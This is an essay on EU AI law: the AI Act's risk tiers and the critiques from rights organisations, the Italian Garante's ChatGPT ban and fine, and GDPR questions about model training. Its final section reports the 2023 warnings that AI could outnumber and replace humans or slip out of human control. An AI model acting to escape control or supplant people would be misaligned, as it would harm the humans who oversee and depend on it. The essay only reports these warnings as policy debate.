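The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and it sets four tiers of risk. It prohibits a short list of practices. Besides the biometric ones, these include harmful manipulation and social scoring, in which a person's general behaviour leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. High-risk systems are legal if they meet a long list of requirements. In the transparency tier, companies mainly have to disclose what they offer, for instance by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk, and their makers have almost no duties under the Act. General-purpose models have separate rules.

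According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that an outside body already has to check for safety. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes AI that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Whether this wording covers software that only selects people for a check, as SyRI did, is open to argument.

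The Act takes its method from product-safety law. The provider, the company or authority that develops a system, has to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records, test its accuracy and make sure that people can oversee it. The provider then checks the system against these requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys. Most providers of Annex III systems do this without an outside body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that such bodies currently have a role in Annex III only for biometric systems. The organisation that uses a system, known as the deployer, has fewer duties. The requirements for Annex III systems were postponed and will apply only from December 2027.

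### Why rights organisations objected

Article 1 states that the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while ensuring a high level of protection for fundamental rights (AGORA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024). EDRi argued in its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) that the spread of AI should not be a policy objective in itself, and that the proposed Act seemed designed more to enable that spread than to limit AI's harms.

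This objection assumes that gains for many people cannot justify violating one person's right. Suppose a benefits office installs software that pays 99 out of 100 claimants faster and wrongly cuts off the other one. Claimants are better off on average, but the one who was cut off was still entitled to the money. The Act requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable", and in practice a company will often decide how much risk to other people's rights is acceptable.

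Rights organisations also doubt that lawmakers can rank harms in advance. In November 2021, 115 of them issued a joint statement, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, which called the risk-based approach "dysfunctional" because the level of risk also depends on the context in which a system is used.

The European Commission's own guidance gives them some support. Its *Migration, asylum and border control management* discusses software that reads licence plates at a border and picks out unusually long journeys. The software is high-risk if it is meant to flag a named traveller as a possible irregular migrant, but not if it is meant to send the vehicle for a technical inspection, even when border guards then routinely check the passengers. The passengers might not notice any difference, but the classification depends on the purpose the provider specifies,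 as the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains.

The third complaint was that product rules give people harmed by a system no claim. The Commission's 2021 proposal set out providers' and deployers' duties to the authorities, but it gave people scored or rejected by an AI system no right to complain or obtain an explanation. EDRi added that a law harmonising the single market might stop a country from setting higher standards. It also expected that the ban on social scoring would not cover most systems like SyRI, because they score people for one purpose. Lawmakers later extended the ban to private companies, as EDRi had wanted, but kept conditions that exclude much ordinary fraud scoring.

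### The case for the tiers

A list lets people know in advance which rules apply to them. A company that writes software for marking exams can read Annex III and know that it will need to document and test its product. Under a pure proportionality test, it might learn this only from a court ruling, and the SyRI judgment came in 2020, six years after the 2014 legislation. Authorities also cannot examine every use of software in Europe, so it makes sense for them to concentrate on areas where mistakes deprive people of a job, a benefit or their freedom.

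The AI Act's duties apply before anyone has been harmed, and a provider has to look for bias whether or not anyone complains. Rights litigation usually requires a person who knows that a system affected them and has the time and money to sue, and few asylum seekers are in that position.

Defenders of the Act can also reply that rights lawyers weigh benefits too. Proportionality requires this for all but a few rights, such as dignity. Lawmakers applied the same test to their own ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without consent. In the European Union's amending law, they wrote that the ban limited free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and that these limits were "closely tailored" and proportionate.

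The Act adds to older law without replacing it. Recital 170 states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies to people whose rights AI has harmed. Annex III covers policing and migration tools only "in so far as their use is permitted" by other laws, so a search that breaks those laws remains unlawful even if the tool used has a CE mark.

These arguments show that rights can sometimes be weighed against benefits, but the two approaches still differ on who weighs them. Under the rights-based approach, an authority that interferes with a right must justify the interference in court. Under the Act, lawmakers weighed rights against benefits in advance for whole classes of systems, and providers deal with the risks that remain. Neither the provider nor the deployer has to show that the system is needed. The appeal to existing remedies is also weaker than it looks, since the parents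 in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had access to courts for years and kept losing.

### An asylum tool under both approaches

A hypothetical asylum office has a large backlog and considers four kinds of software. The classifications under the Act follow the European Commission's examples.

| What the software does | Under the AI Act | Under the proportionality test |
|---|---|---|
| Checks whether files are complete | Exempt from the high-risk rules | Minor interference, easy to justify |
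| Lists all location data from applicants' phones, without comment | Possibly exempt, as a preparatory task | Serious interference; the office must show that milder means are not enough |
| Ranks applicants by how credible their accounts seem | High-risk, but legal if provider and office meet their duties | Needs a clear legal basis, proof of necessity and a way to contest the ranking |
| Forecasts arrivals from aggregate data | Not high-risk | Hard to challenge until an authority acts on the forecast |

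The credibility ranking is subject to the most requirements under the Act. It falls under Annex III because it helps officials examine asylum applications, and the provider cannot claim an exemption because the system evaluates people automatically. The provider must test the system, certify it and enter it in a non-public register. The asylum office must write an impact assessment and report the result to the supervisory authority. If the office rejects an applicant partly because of the ranking, it must explain what role the ranking played.

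Suppose 10,000 of the applicants are genuine refugees, of whom 1,000 speak a minority language. The software wrongly ranks 180 of the majority (2%) and 80 of the minority (8%) as not credible. The overall error rate is 2.6%, which a provider might consider acceptable. A careful provider would notice the gap between the groups, since the Act requires it to examine the data for bias, but the Act sets no maximum for that gap. A judge hearing the case of one of the 80 would ask why speakers of the applicant's language were four times as likely to be disbelieved, and the office would have to justify the difference.

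The difference is widest for the phone software. Extracting someone's movements from a phone is equally intrusive whether the software draws conclusions from them or only lists them. Under the Commission's guidance, though, software that draws conclusions is high-risk, while software that only lists movements may be exempt. Germany's Federal Administrative Court looked at the intrusion itself. In February 2023 it ruled that the asylum office had unlawfully searched an Afghan woman's phone when she registered, because it had not first considered less intrusive ways to establish her identity and origin.

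The forecasting software is a problem for both approaches. A government could use it to decide where to send border patrols, which might stop people from reaching a place where they could apply for asylum. But a forecast from aggregate data does not identify anyone, so a court would struggle to find a victim at that stage. This is one reason rights organisations wanted lawmakers to ban some uses outright rather than leave them to the courts.

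### From the coalition's demands to the final text

The signatories of the 2021 statement included the Dutch lawyers' group NJCM, which had sued over SyRI, and the Future of Life Institute, better known for its concern about existential risk. The institute did not sign the next joint statement, Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues*, which 150 organisations issued in July 2023. By then, the Council and Parliament had adopted their positions, so the coalition could respond to specific proposals. It repeated its earlier demands and added new ones. Its main new demand was to remove two of the Council's additions, a way for providers to opt out of the high-risk tier and a general exemption for national security.

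| Issue | Coalition's demand | Parliament | Council | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | All deployers of high-risk systems | Nearly all of them | None | Mainly public bodies and public services |
| Complaints | Complaint, court remedy, standing for public interest groups | Complaint, explanation, court remedy | Complaint | Complaint, explanation |
| Public register of deployers | All for high-risk systems; public sector for every system | Public bodies and the largest platforms | Public bodies, except police and migration | Public bodies; closed section for police and migration |
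| Predictive policing | Ban, including forecasts about places | Ban | High-risk | Ban on some forecasts about individuals |
| Opt-out from high-risk tier | None | If there is no "significant risk" | If the output is "purely accessory" | For four kinds of minor task |
| National security | No general exemption | No general exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| Migration | Bans on risk profiling and on forecasts used to stop migration | High-risk, including forecasts | High-risk, with less transparency | High-risk, without forecasts and with less transparency |

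Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. The coalition had already compared the text with its demands in AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). It welcomed the accessibility requirements for high-risk systems but objected that European companies may still export systems that the Act bans in the EU.

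A fundamental rights impact assessment is a written assessment, made before an AI system is used, of how the system may affect people's rights. The Commission had not proposed one, and the coalition counts it among its successes. According to Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must carry one out. An ordinary company that uses AI to choose among job applicants does not have to, although recruitment is in Annex III.

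AlgorithmWatch's main criticism is that deployers must list the risks but have no explicit duty to prevent them or to judge whether they are acceptable under fundamental rights law. A deployer could therefore describe a serious risk accurately, plan what to do if it materialised, and still use the system. Negotiators also removed a requirement to consult outsiders. Under one of the Act's recitals, deployers "could involve" affected groups and independent experts. The 2026 amendments let deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment, and the Commission's AI Office will supply a questionnaire. This saves work but may encourage deployers to fill in the form without much thought, especially since FRA found that many of them do not know how to assess such risks.

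Even a weak duty would have made some difference in the SyRI case, where the State had carried out only one data protection assessment for the whole system. The State would now have to consider claimants' rights as well as their data, and publish a summary.

Article 85 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act nationally. AlgorithmWatch regretted that public interest organisations had no such right. That view seems too pessimistic, because an association is a legal person and the article does not require complainants to be victims themselves.

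The authority has to take a complaint into account in its work, but the more serious weakness is that the Act neither obliges it to decide the case nor gives the complainant a way to challenge inaction in court. The GDPR does both. Parliament had wanted a court remedy in the AI Act too, but the final text is closer to the Council's version. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* issues a reference number, and the office may pass a complaint on to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

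People can also ask for an explanation when a high-risk system has contributed to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to *Section 4*, an online guide to these provisions, they will be the most likely source of scrutiny that does not begin with a regulator. With such a right, the Dutch parents could have learned what part any risk score played in their cases, though this would not have reduced their debts.

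The Commission had proposed a public database in which providers would list their high-risk systems. The coalition persuaded lawmakers to include deployers, because a list of products does not tell residents whether their city uses one. Public bodies now have to register their use and summarise their impact assessments, but private companies do not. Police and migration authorities provide less information, in a section that only officials can read. Police have some reason for this secrecy, since suspects could otherwise learn how to avoid detection. The Dutch government made the same argument for SyRI, but it does not explain why even a system's existence should be kept from the public.

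Parliament wanted a complete ban on predictive policing, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* (2023). The final Act bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime, but only if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. A prediction that also draws on a criminal record will probably count as high-risk and remain legal. Forecasts of where crime will happen are still neither banned nor classed as high-risk.

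The coalition fought hardest against the provision that lets providers opt out of the high-risk tier. In the Commission's proposal, every use in Annex III was high-risk. Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, which 118 organisations signed, objected that a company could now decide whether the law applied to it. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Computer Weekly that providers would have a strong incentive to opt out. He also wondered who would sell a system that served an Annex III purpose but was purely accessory to the decision.

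Negotiators kept the filter but narrowed it. A provider can use it for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, finds patterns in past decisions, or prepares an assessment, but never for a system that profiles people. The profiling rule should cover most tools that score or rank claimants, and it is probably the most valuable concession the filter's critics obtained. The Commission's examples answer Leufer's question, since many suppliers do sell software that transcribes interviews or checks forms.

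Transcription software can still cause harm. If it mistranslates an asylum seeker's account of why she fled, an official may reject her as unreliable, yet the high-risk rules on accuracy would not apply. The Commission does not extend the exemption to software that adds things the applicant did not say, but an official may have to compare the transcript carefully with the recording to notice the additions.

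Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Parliament's version would have required them to notify an authority and given it three months to respond. Under the final Act, they must write down their reasons, register the system and show the assessment to an authority on request. The public entry must still name the condition on which the provider relies, such as a narrow procedural task, but the 2026 amendments removed the short summary of the provider's reasons.

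The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classifying AI systems as high-risk. It released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May and, according to Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* (2026), took comments until 23 June. The final guidelines will not be binding, so courts may eventually classify systems differently.

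The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private companies. In defence of this exemption, governments can cite the EU's founding treaties, which leave national security to the member states. In Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), twelve organisations argued that a blanket exemption contradicts both the treaties and the case law. The case law gives them some support. In 2020 the Court of Justice applied EU privacy law to data that phone companies had to hand over to intelligence services, although the governments had invoked national security.

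The exemption also affects whether the Charter applies, because the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. If no other EU statute applies to an intelligence service's software, people have to rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The exemption does not cover police who use the same system against ordinary crime.

The coalition obtained none of the bans it had asked for on migration. The Act classifies individual risk scores as high-risk but leaves out migration forecasts. AlgorithmWatch also complains that AI in the EU's large migration and border databases does not have to comply until 2030. Parliament had sided with the coalition on most issues, but the Act also needed the governments' approval.

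### What legal scholars expect

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as a response to the risks of AI for individuals and society, but doubts that it will work. *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?*, a 2025 book chapter by Smuha and Karen Yeung, argues that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit (2025) examine a related difficulty in *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights*. No test can measure whether a ranking of asylum seekers respects their dignity in the way a laboratory can measure whether a toy contains too much lead.

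These are predictions based on the text, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Much will depend on how often authorities check providers' assessments. Self-assessment could become fairly strict if regulators regularly asked for the documents supporting providers' use of the filter, but that would take more than a handful of staff. The 2026 amendments also clarified that equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain this documentation through the market surveillance authority. They could then use it in a discrimination case, where older law provides the remedies.

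### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe has its own treaty on AI, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which starts from rights. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It does not sort products into tiers. States that join must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, and must provide remedies for violations. They must also assess risks and impacts, so this rights-based treaty also uses some of the methods of risk regulation.

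The Council of Europe's AI convention is much vaguer than the AI Act and has large gaps. It excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect national security. Nobody can bring a case under it before the European Court of Human Rights, which applies only the European Convention on Human Rights.

States may also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies by implementing the AI Act. The treaty is therefore unlikely to add much to what the Act already offers someone in the EU with a complaint against a company.

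Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. By October, 21 parties had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, as *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

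## The Italian ChatGPT ban and data protection law

In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order that led the American company OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country. The Garante acted under the GDPR, and in 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law, because the case by then belonged to Ireland's data protection authority.

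### From the leak to the return of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine, the bug affected 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour window, including up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed it the same day.

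Press reports of this fairly small leak prompted the Garante to examine ChatGPT as a whole. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and had not told people about the training. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages. These were its main objections, and they had little to do with the leak. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy at the time, but OpenAI had trained its models on text from the public internet, which could include the data of almost anyone in the country.

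On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a notice about the training and show it to users before they registered. It had to let users and non-users object to the use of their data and have false information corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training and had to choose consent or legitimate interest. It also had to ask users for their age, submit a plan for proper age checks, and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

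ChatGPT returned on 28 April, the date of the Garante's announcement according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). OpenAI had told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false information, so that problem was unsolved when the service returned.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with real changes to the product, including the notice and the age check. OpenAI had let users opt out of training from the start, but it confirmed to the Garante that non-users gained this option only after the authority intervened.

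### The alleged breaches

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and decided on the fine on 2 November. It assessed ChatGPT mostly as it was on 30 March 2023.

| Allegation | Garante's conclusion | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No documented legal basis for training | Breach | €9 million for these three together |
| Too little information about training | Breach | |
| No age checks | Breach | |
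| Leak not reported to the Garante | Breach | €320,000 |
| Information campaign not carried out as ordered | Breach | €5.68 million |
| Inaccurate information about people | Sent to the Irish authority | None |

The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis by 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT. OpenAI's first draft assessment dated from February 2023. OpenAI argued that the GDPR had not applied to it until people in the EU discovered ChatGPT and began using it as a service. The Garante replied that a company offers a service when it makes it available, whether or not it expects the service to succeed. The finding was narrower than the public announcement suggested. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* quotes the Garante as saying that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", but the Garante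 did not rule in its decision on whether legitimate interest, the basis OpenAI had since chosen, was valid.

The transparency breach was simpler. OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English, and users could not read it before entering their data. It did not explain that OpenAI trained its models on personal data, and it contained no information for non-users. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts and research papers it had published since 2016, but the Garante answered that ordinary people had no reason to read them.

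ChatGPT's terms excluded children under 13 and required parental permission for anyone under 18, but OpenAI checked neither. The company argued that no law obliged it to verify ages. The Garante replied that OpenAI relied on contracts with its users and, without any check, could not show that those with minors were valid. OpenAI later hired Yoti, which can estimate a user's age from a selfie, but its average error of 1.79 years is too large to reliably distinguish 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds.

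The allegation about accuracy arose because ChatGPT sometimes generates made-up facts about people, while the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI said that it warned users about errors and that nobody can make a language model completely accurate. A task force of European data protection authorities had concluded in May 2024 that companies that give such warnings must still meet the accuracy requirement. The Garante passed the matter to Ireland because it considered the breach to be ongoing.

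A company must report a leak to the competent authority within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. OpenAI reported this one in time, but to the Irish authority, assuming it would inform the other authorities. OpenAI had no Irish company until the next day. The Garante treated reporting to the wrong authority as a minor mistake.

More than a third of the fine was for OpenAI's handling of the information campaign. The company had arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers without agreeing the content with the Garante. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was almost 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. The Garante had based the fine on worldwide turnover, as the GDPR provides, and it came to 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover.

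### The one-stop-shop and the annulment

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that handles the data of people across the EU has a single lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment, so that it does not face a separate investigation in every country. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, the other authorities can object, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) resolves disputes between them. The rule does not cover companies without an EU establishment, so any national authority can act against them on its own territory.

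OpenAI moved from the second position to the first while the Italian case was under way.

| Date | Event | Competent authority |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Each national authority |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI founds its Irish company | Each national authority |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its emergency order | Each national authority |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings | Each national authority |
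| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority recognises the company as OpenAI's EU establishment | Irish authority |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante decides on the fine | Irish authority |

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before 15 February 2024, because it had been competent when they happened. In its view, only continuing breaches had to go to the Irish regulator, and it had sent them there. Both sides relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion on what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment during a case.

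In Tribunale di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla agreed with OpenAI. The EDPB had written in an opinion that any pending proceeding moves to the new lead authority, and that only a final decision fixes which authority is competent. The Garante had made no final decision by 15 February. The Garante had stressed that the opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing breaches, but the judge pointed out that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also objected that, under the Garante's theory, a court would have to examine the breach before it could decide who was allowed to investigate it. Other national authorities had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

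The judge's reading seems closer to the opinion's wording, but the opinion is not binding, and the GDPR does not explicitly regulate a change of establishment during a case. Because the question was new, the judge made each side pay its own costs, and a higher court could well decide it differently.

The judge decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. She did not consider whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, had informed people properly or should have checked their ages. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga make the same point, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The judge also did not find the 2023 ban unlawful. OpenAI had challenged only the November 2024 decision, and she accepted that the Garante had opened the proceedings lawfully.

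The ruling allows a company under investigation to change its regulator by setting up an office elsewhere in the EU. PPC Land (2026) notes that the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives. But without a rule of this kind, around 30 authorities could punish the same conduct. The Garante was also responsible for some of the delay, because it opened formal proceedings ten months after the emergency order and only 20 days before Ireland's regulator took over.

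In March 2026, before the court had published its reasons, the Garante said it could not yet decide whether to appeal. The court published them in May. In June, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), published by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, described the Italian case as closed "for now" and predicted that the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) would deal with the alleged breaches.

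Critics doubt that the DPC will be strict. PPC Land quotes the Austrian privacy group noyb, which says the DPC has collected only 0.6% of its fines on large technology companies. Companies have appealed many of these fines, so the figure partly reflects slow courts. The DPC does much of its AI work through talks with companies. In September 2026, it reported a significant increase in such contacts, driven partly by generative AI (Data Protection Commission, 2026). On 4 December, it announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that it had been talking to several global companies about AI agents and model training.

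### Whether a model contains personal data

During training, a language model's developer adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the next fragment of text well, but does not store the original pages in it. In its hearing before the Garante, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's model is not a database and that personal data lose their material form once software has split the text into fragments. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a similar view in a July 2024 discussion paper. On that view, people have rights over what a company puts into a model and what comes out, but not over the model itself.

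Some models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word, especially passages that occur many times. Like a model, a compressed file consists only of numbers, yet it can contain an address. In November 2025 a Munich court held in a copyright case that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce them.

The EDPB took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the DPC's request. The opinion treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it is very unlikely either that someone could extract those data from the model or that a user could obtain them through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means someone might reasonably use, and the developer needs documents to support it.

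Suppose a query to a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain person's private address. Someone who automates three million independent attempts has a 95% chance of obtaining the address at least once, though they might be unable to tell it from the wrong answers. The EDPB set no numerical limit, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about such a model.

If a model contains personal data, people can ask to have their data erased from it, and every company that runs a copy has duties under the GDPR. The EDPB accepts that an authority may order a developer to delete an unlawfully trained model, if this is proportionate. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR still covers the collection of the training text and any personal data in users' conversations, but not the model.

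### Legitimate interest and scraped text

OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of the text for the first phase of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. No company could obtain consent from everyone mentioned on those pages, and most of them have no contract with OpenAI, so in practice legitimate interest is the remaining legal basis for using their data. A company can rely on it if it needs the data to pursue a lawful interest and the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

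Developers argue that the text is already public and that they want to teach a model language, not to find out about individuals. OpenAI said that it excluded websites with large amounts of personal data but could not remove all personal information, because a model needs it to learn how people write and what they ask. Critics argue that someone who posted in a patients' forum in 2009 could hardly have expected this use and may never learn of it, which makes a right to object of little use to them.

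In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can justify training but did not approve any particular model. A developer must consider whether it could use less personal data, and it cannot assume that people expect their data to be used for training merely because the data are public. Safeguards such as excluding certain websites or offering an unconditional right to object can help the developer's interest outweigh people's rights. The opinion did not address sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, for which the GDPR requires more than a legitimate interest. Sensitive data may be the most serious legal problem with scraping, since a developer cannot easily find all such data among billions of pages.

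German courts considered these questions in disputes over Meta's plan to train AI on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 after noyb filed complaints in several countries and the DPC intervened. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta resumed it in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object and technical safeguards. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May 2025. After a preliminary examination, it accepted Meta's legitimate interest, partly because the posts were already public and users could object or make them private.

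The Cologne judges also held that the ban on processing sensitive data about people who appear in other users' posts would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data. That solution is practical but open to doubt, because people often do not know what others have posted about them. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a similar application for lack of urgency. Both rulings came in interim proceedings and do not bind other countries. They also help Meta, which can notify its own users, more than they help companies that scrape the web. The Commission has proposed to settle the question by amending the GDPR in favour of AI developers.

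### Correcting or erasing false statements

A language model has no entry for a person's date of birth that a clerk could look up and correct, as they could in an ordinary database. If the model has learned little about a village doctor, it may still produce a plausible birthday, which will be right about once in 365 attempts. According to Garante Privacy, OpenAI tries to correct such errors with additional training and, if that fails, filters the information out of ChatGPT's answers. When someone successfully requests erasure, OpenAI also leaves their data out of the training of future models.

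In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI had said that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The group brought a more serious case to the Norwegian authority in March 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a man that he had murdered two of his children, in an answer that also included correct details about his family and home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

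For the Norwegian man, a filter that reliably suppressed the accusation would be nearly as good as a correction. A filter is a worse solution for a politician, because voters would lose accurate information too. Filtering a common name can also block answers about everyone else with that name. Filters fail once a developer has published a model for download, since anyone can then run the model without the filter.

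### Other fines and bans

The Garante has fined other generative AI companies besides OpenAI. In 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for similar failings dating from February 2023, within the period of ChatGPT's launch. It has also fined the maker of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. The subtitle of the Cross-Border Data Forum article refers to "One Fine" for generative AI in Europe, but the text makes the narrower claim that no other European authority had issued a final decision about the period of ChatGPT's launch.

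Authorities have achieved more with bans and negotiations than with fines. In January 2025 the Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after the companies behind it denied that EU law applied to them, and the ban was still in place in March 2026. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop this use permanently, and the case ended within weeks. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. In February 2026 it opened another into the sexualised images of real people that users had produced with Grok.

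Such agreements can change a product much faster than a fine that is contested in court for years. But they create no precedent, so other companies learn little about what the law requires. The public also cannot see how much an authority conceded.

### The reach of data protection law

The Italian order showed how quickly data protection law can affect a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks. A national regulator restricted one of the world's best-known AI products ten days after a leak, when the EU had no law on AI. National authorities can still take urgent provisional measures against a company whose lead authority is in another country, but only for up to three months.

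The Garante's nine conditions dealt with personal data and children's access, not with the model's capabilities or what else people might do with it. If a chatbot gave instructions for making a nerve agent, those instructions would not be personal data. A data protection authority could stop the chatbot only over another fault, such as unlawful scraping, and would have to let it return once the developer had corrected that fault. The GDPR covers bias only in part. It applies when an employer uses a model to assess a named applicant, but not when a model writes stories in which every nurse is a woman.

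Other EU laws fill some of these gaps. In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because it had 159 million monthly users (Kitson, 2026, *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*). The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce serious risks from the service, including risks to public health and elections.

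Data protection law can apply while a model is being trained, before its release, but the Garante treated its power over OpenAI as starting only on the day the company offered ChatGPT to people in the EU. On that reasoning, a developer with no EU establishment could train and test a model on Europeans' data for years before an authority could intervene. An authority could act sooner if the scraping itself counted as monitoring people's behaviour, as authorities decided in the case of Clearview AI.

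## How rights organisations answered the extinction warnings

In March 2023, the month the Garante acted against ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The American non-profit had signed the rights organisations' joint statement on the AI Act in 2021, but this letter was about a different danger. Its signatories warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026). They also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

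The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, followed on 30 May with a 22-word statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Next Web's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) names some of them: the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google to talk about AI's dangers, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The statement contained no evidence and proposed no policy, so governments could agree with it without committing to anything.

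European politicians who responded to the warnings treated them as another reason to pass and extend the AI Act. Rights organisations mostly objected that the warnings drew attention away from people AI was already harming.

### The replies from Parliament and the Commission

Twelve members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the AI Act replied to the pause letter in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (April 2023). They belonged to five political groups and included both lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache. They disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" and did not support a pause. But they conceded that AI was advancing faster than policymakers had expected, and that an Act written for specific high-risk uses also needed rules for powerful general-purpose models. They asked the presidents of the European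 Commission and the United States to convene a summit on how to control such models, and called on companies to keep control of what they were building.

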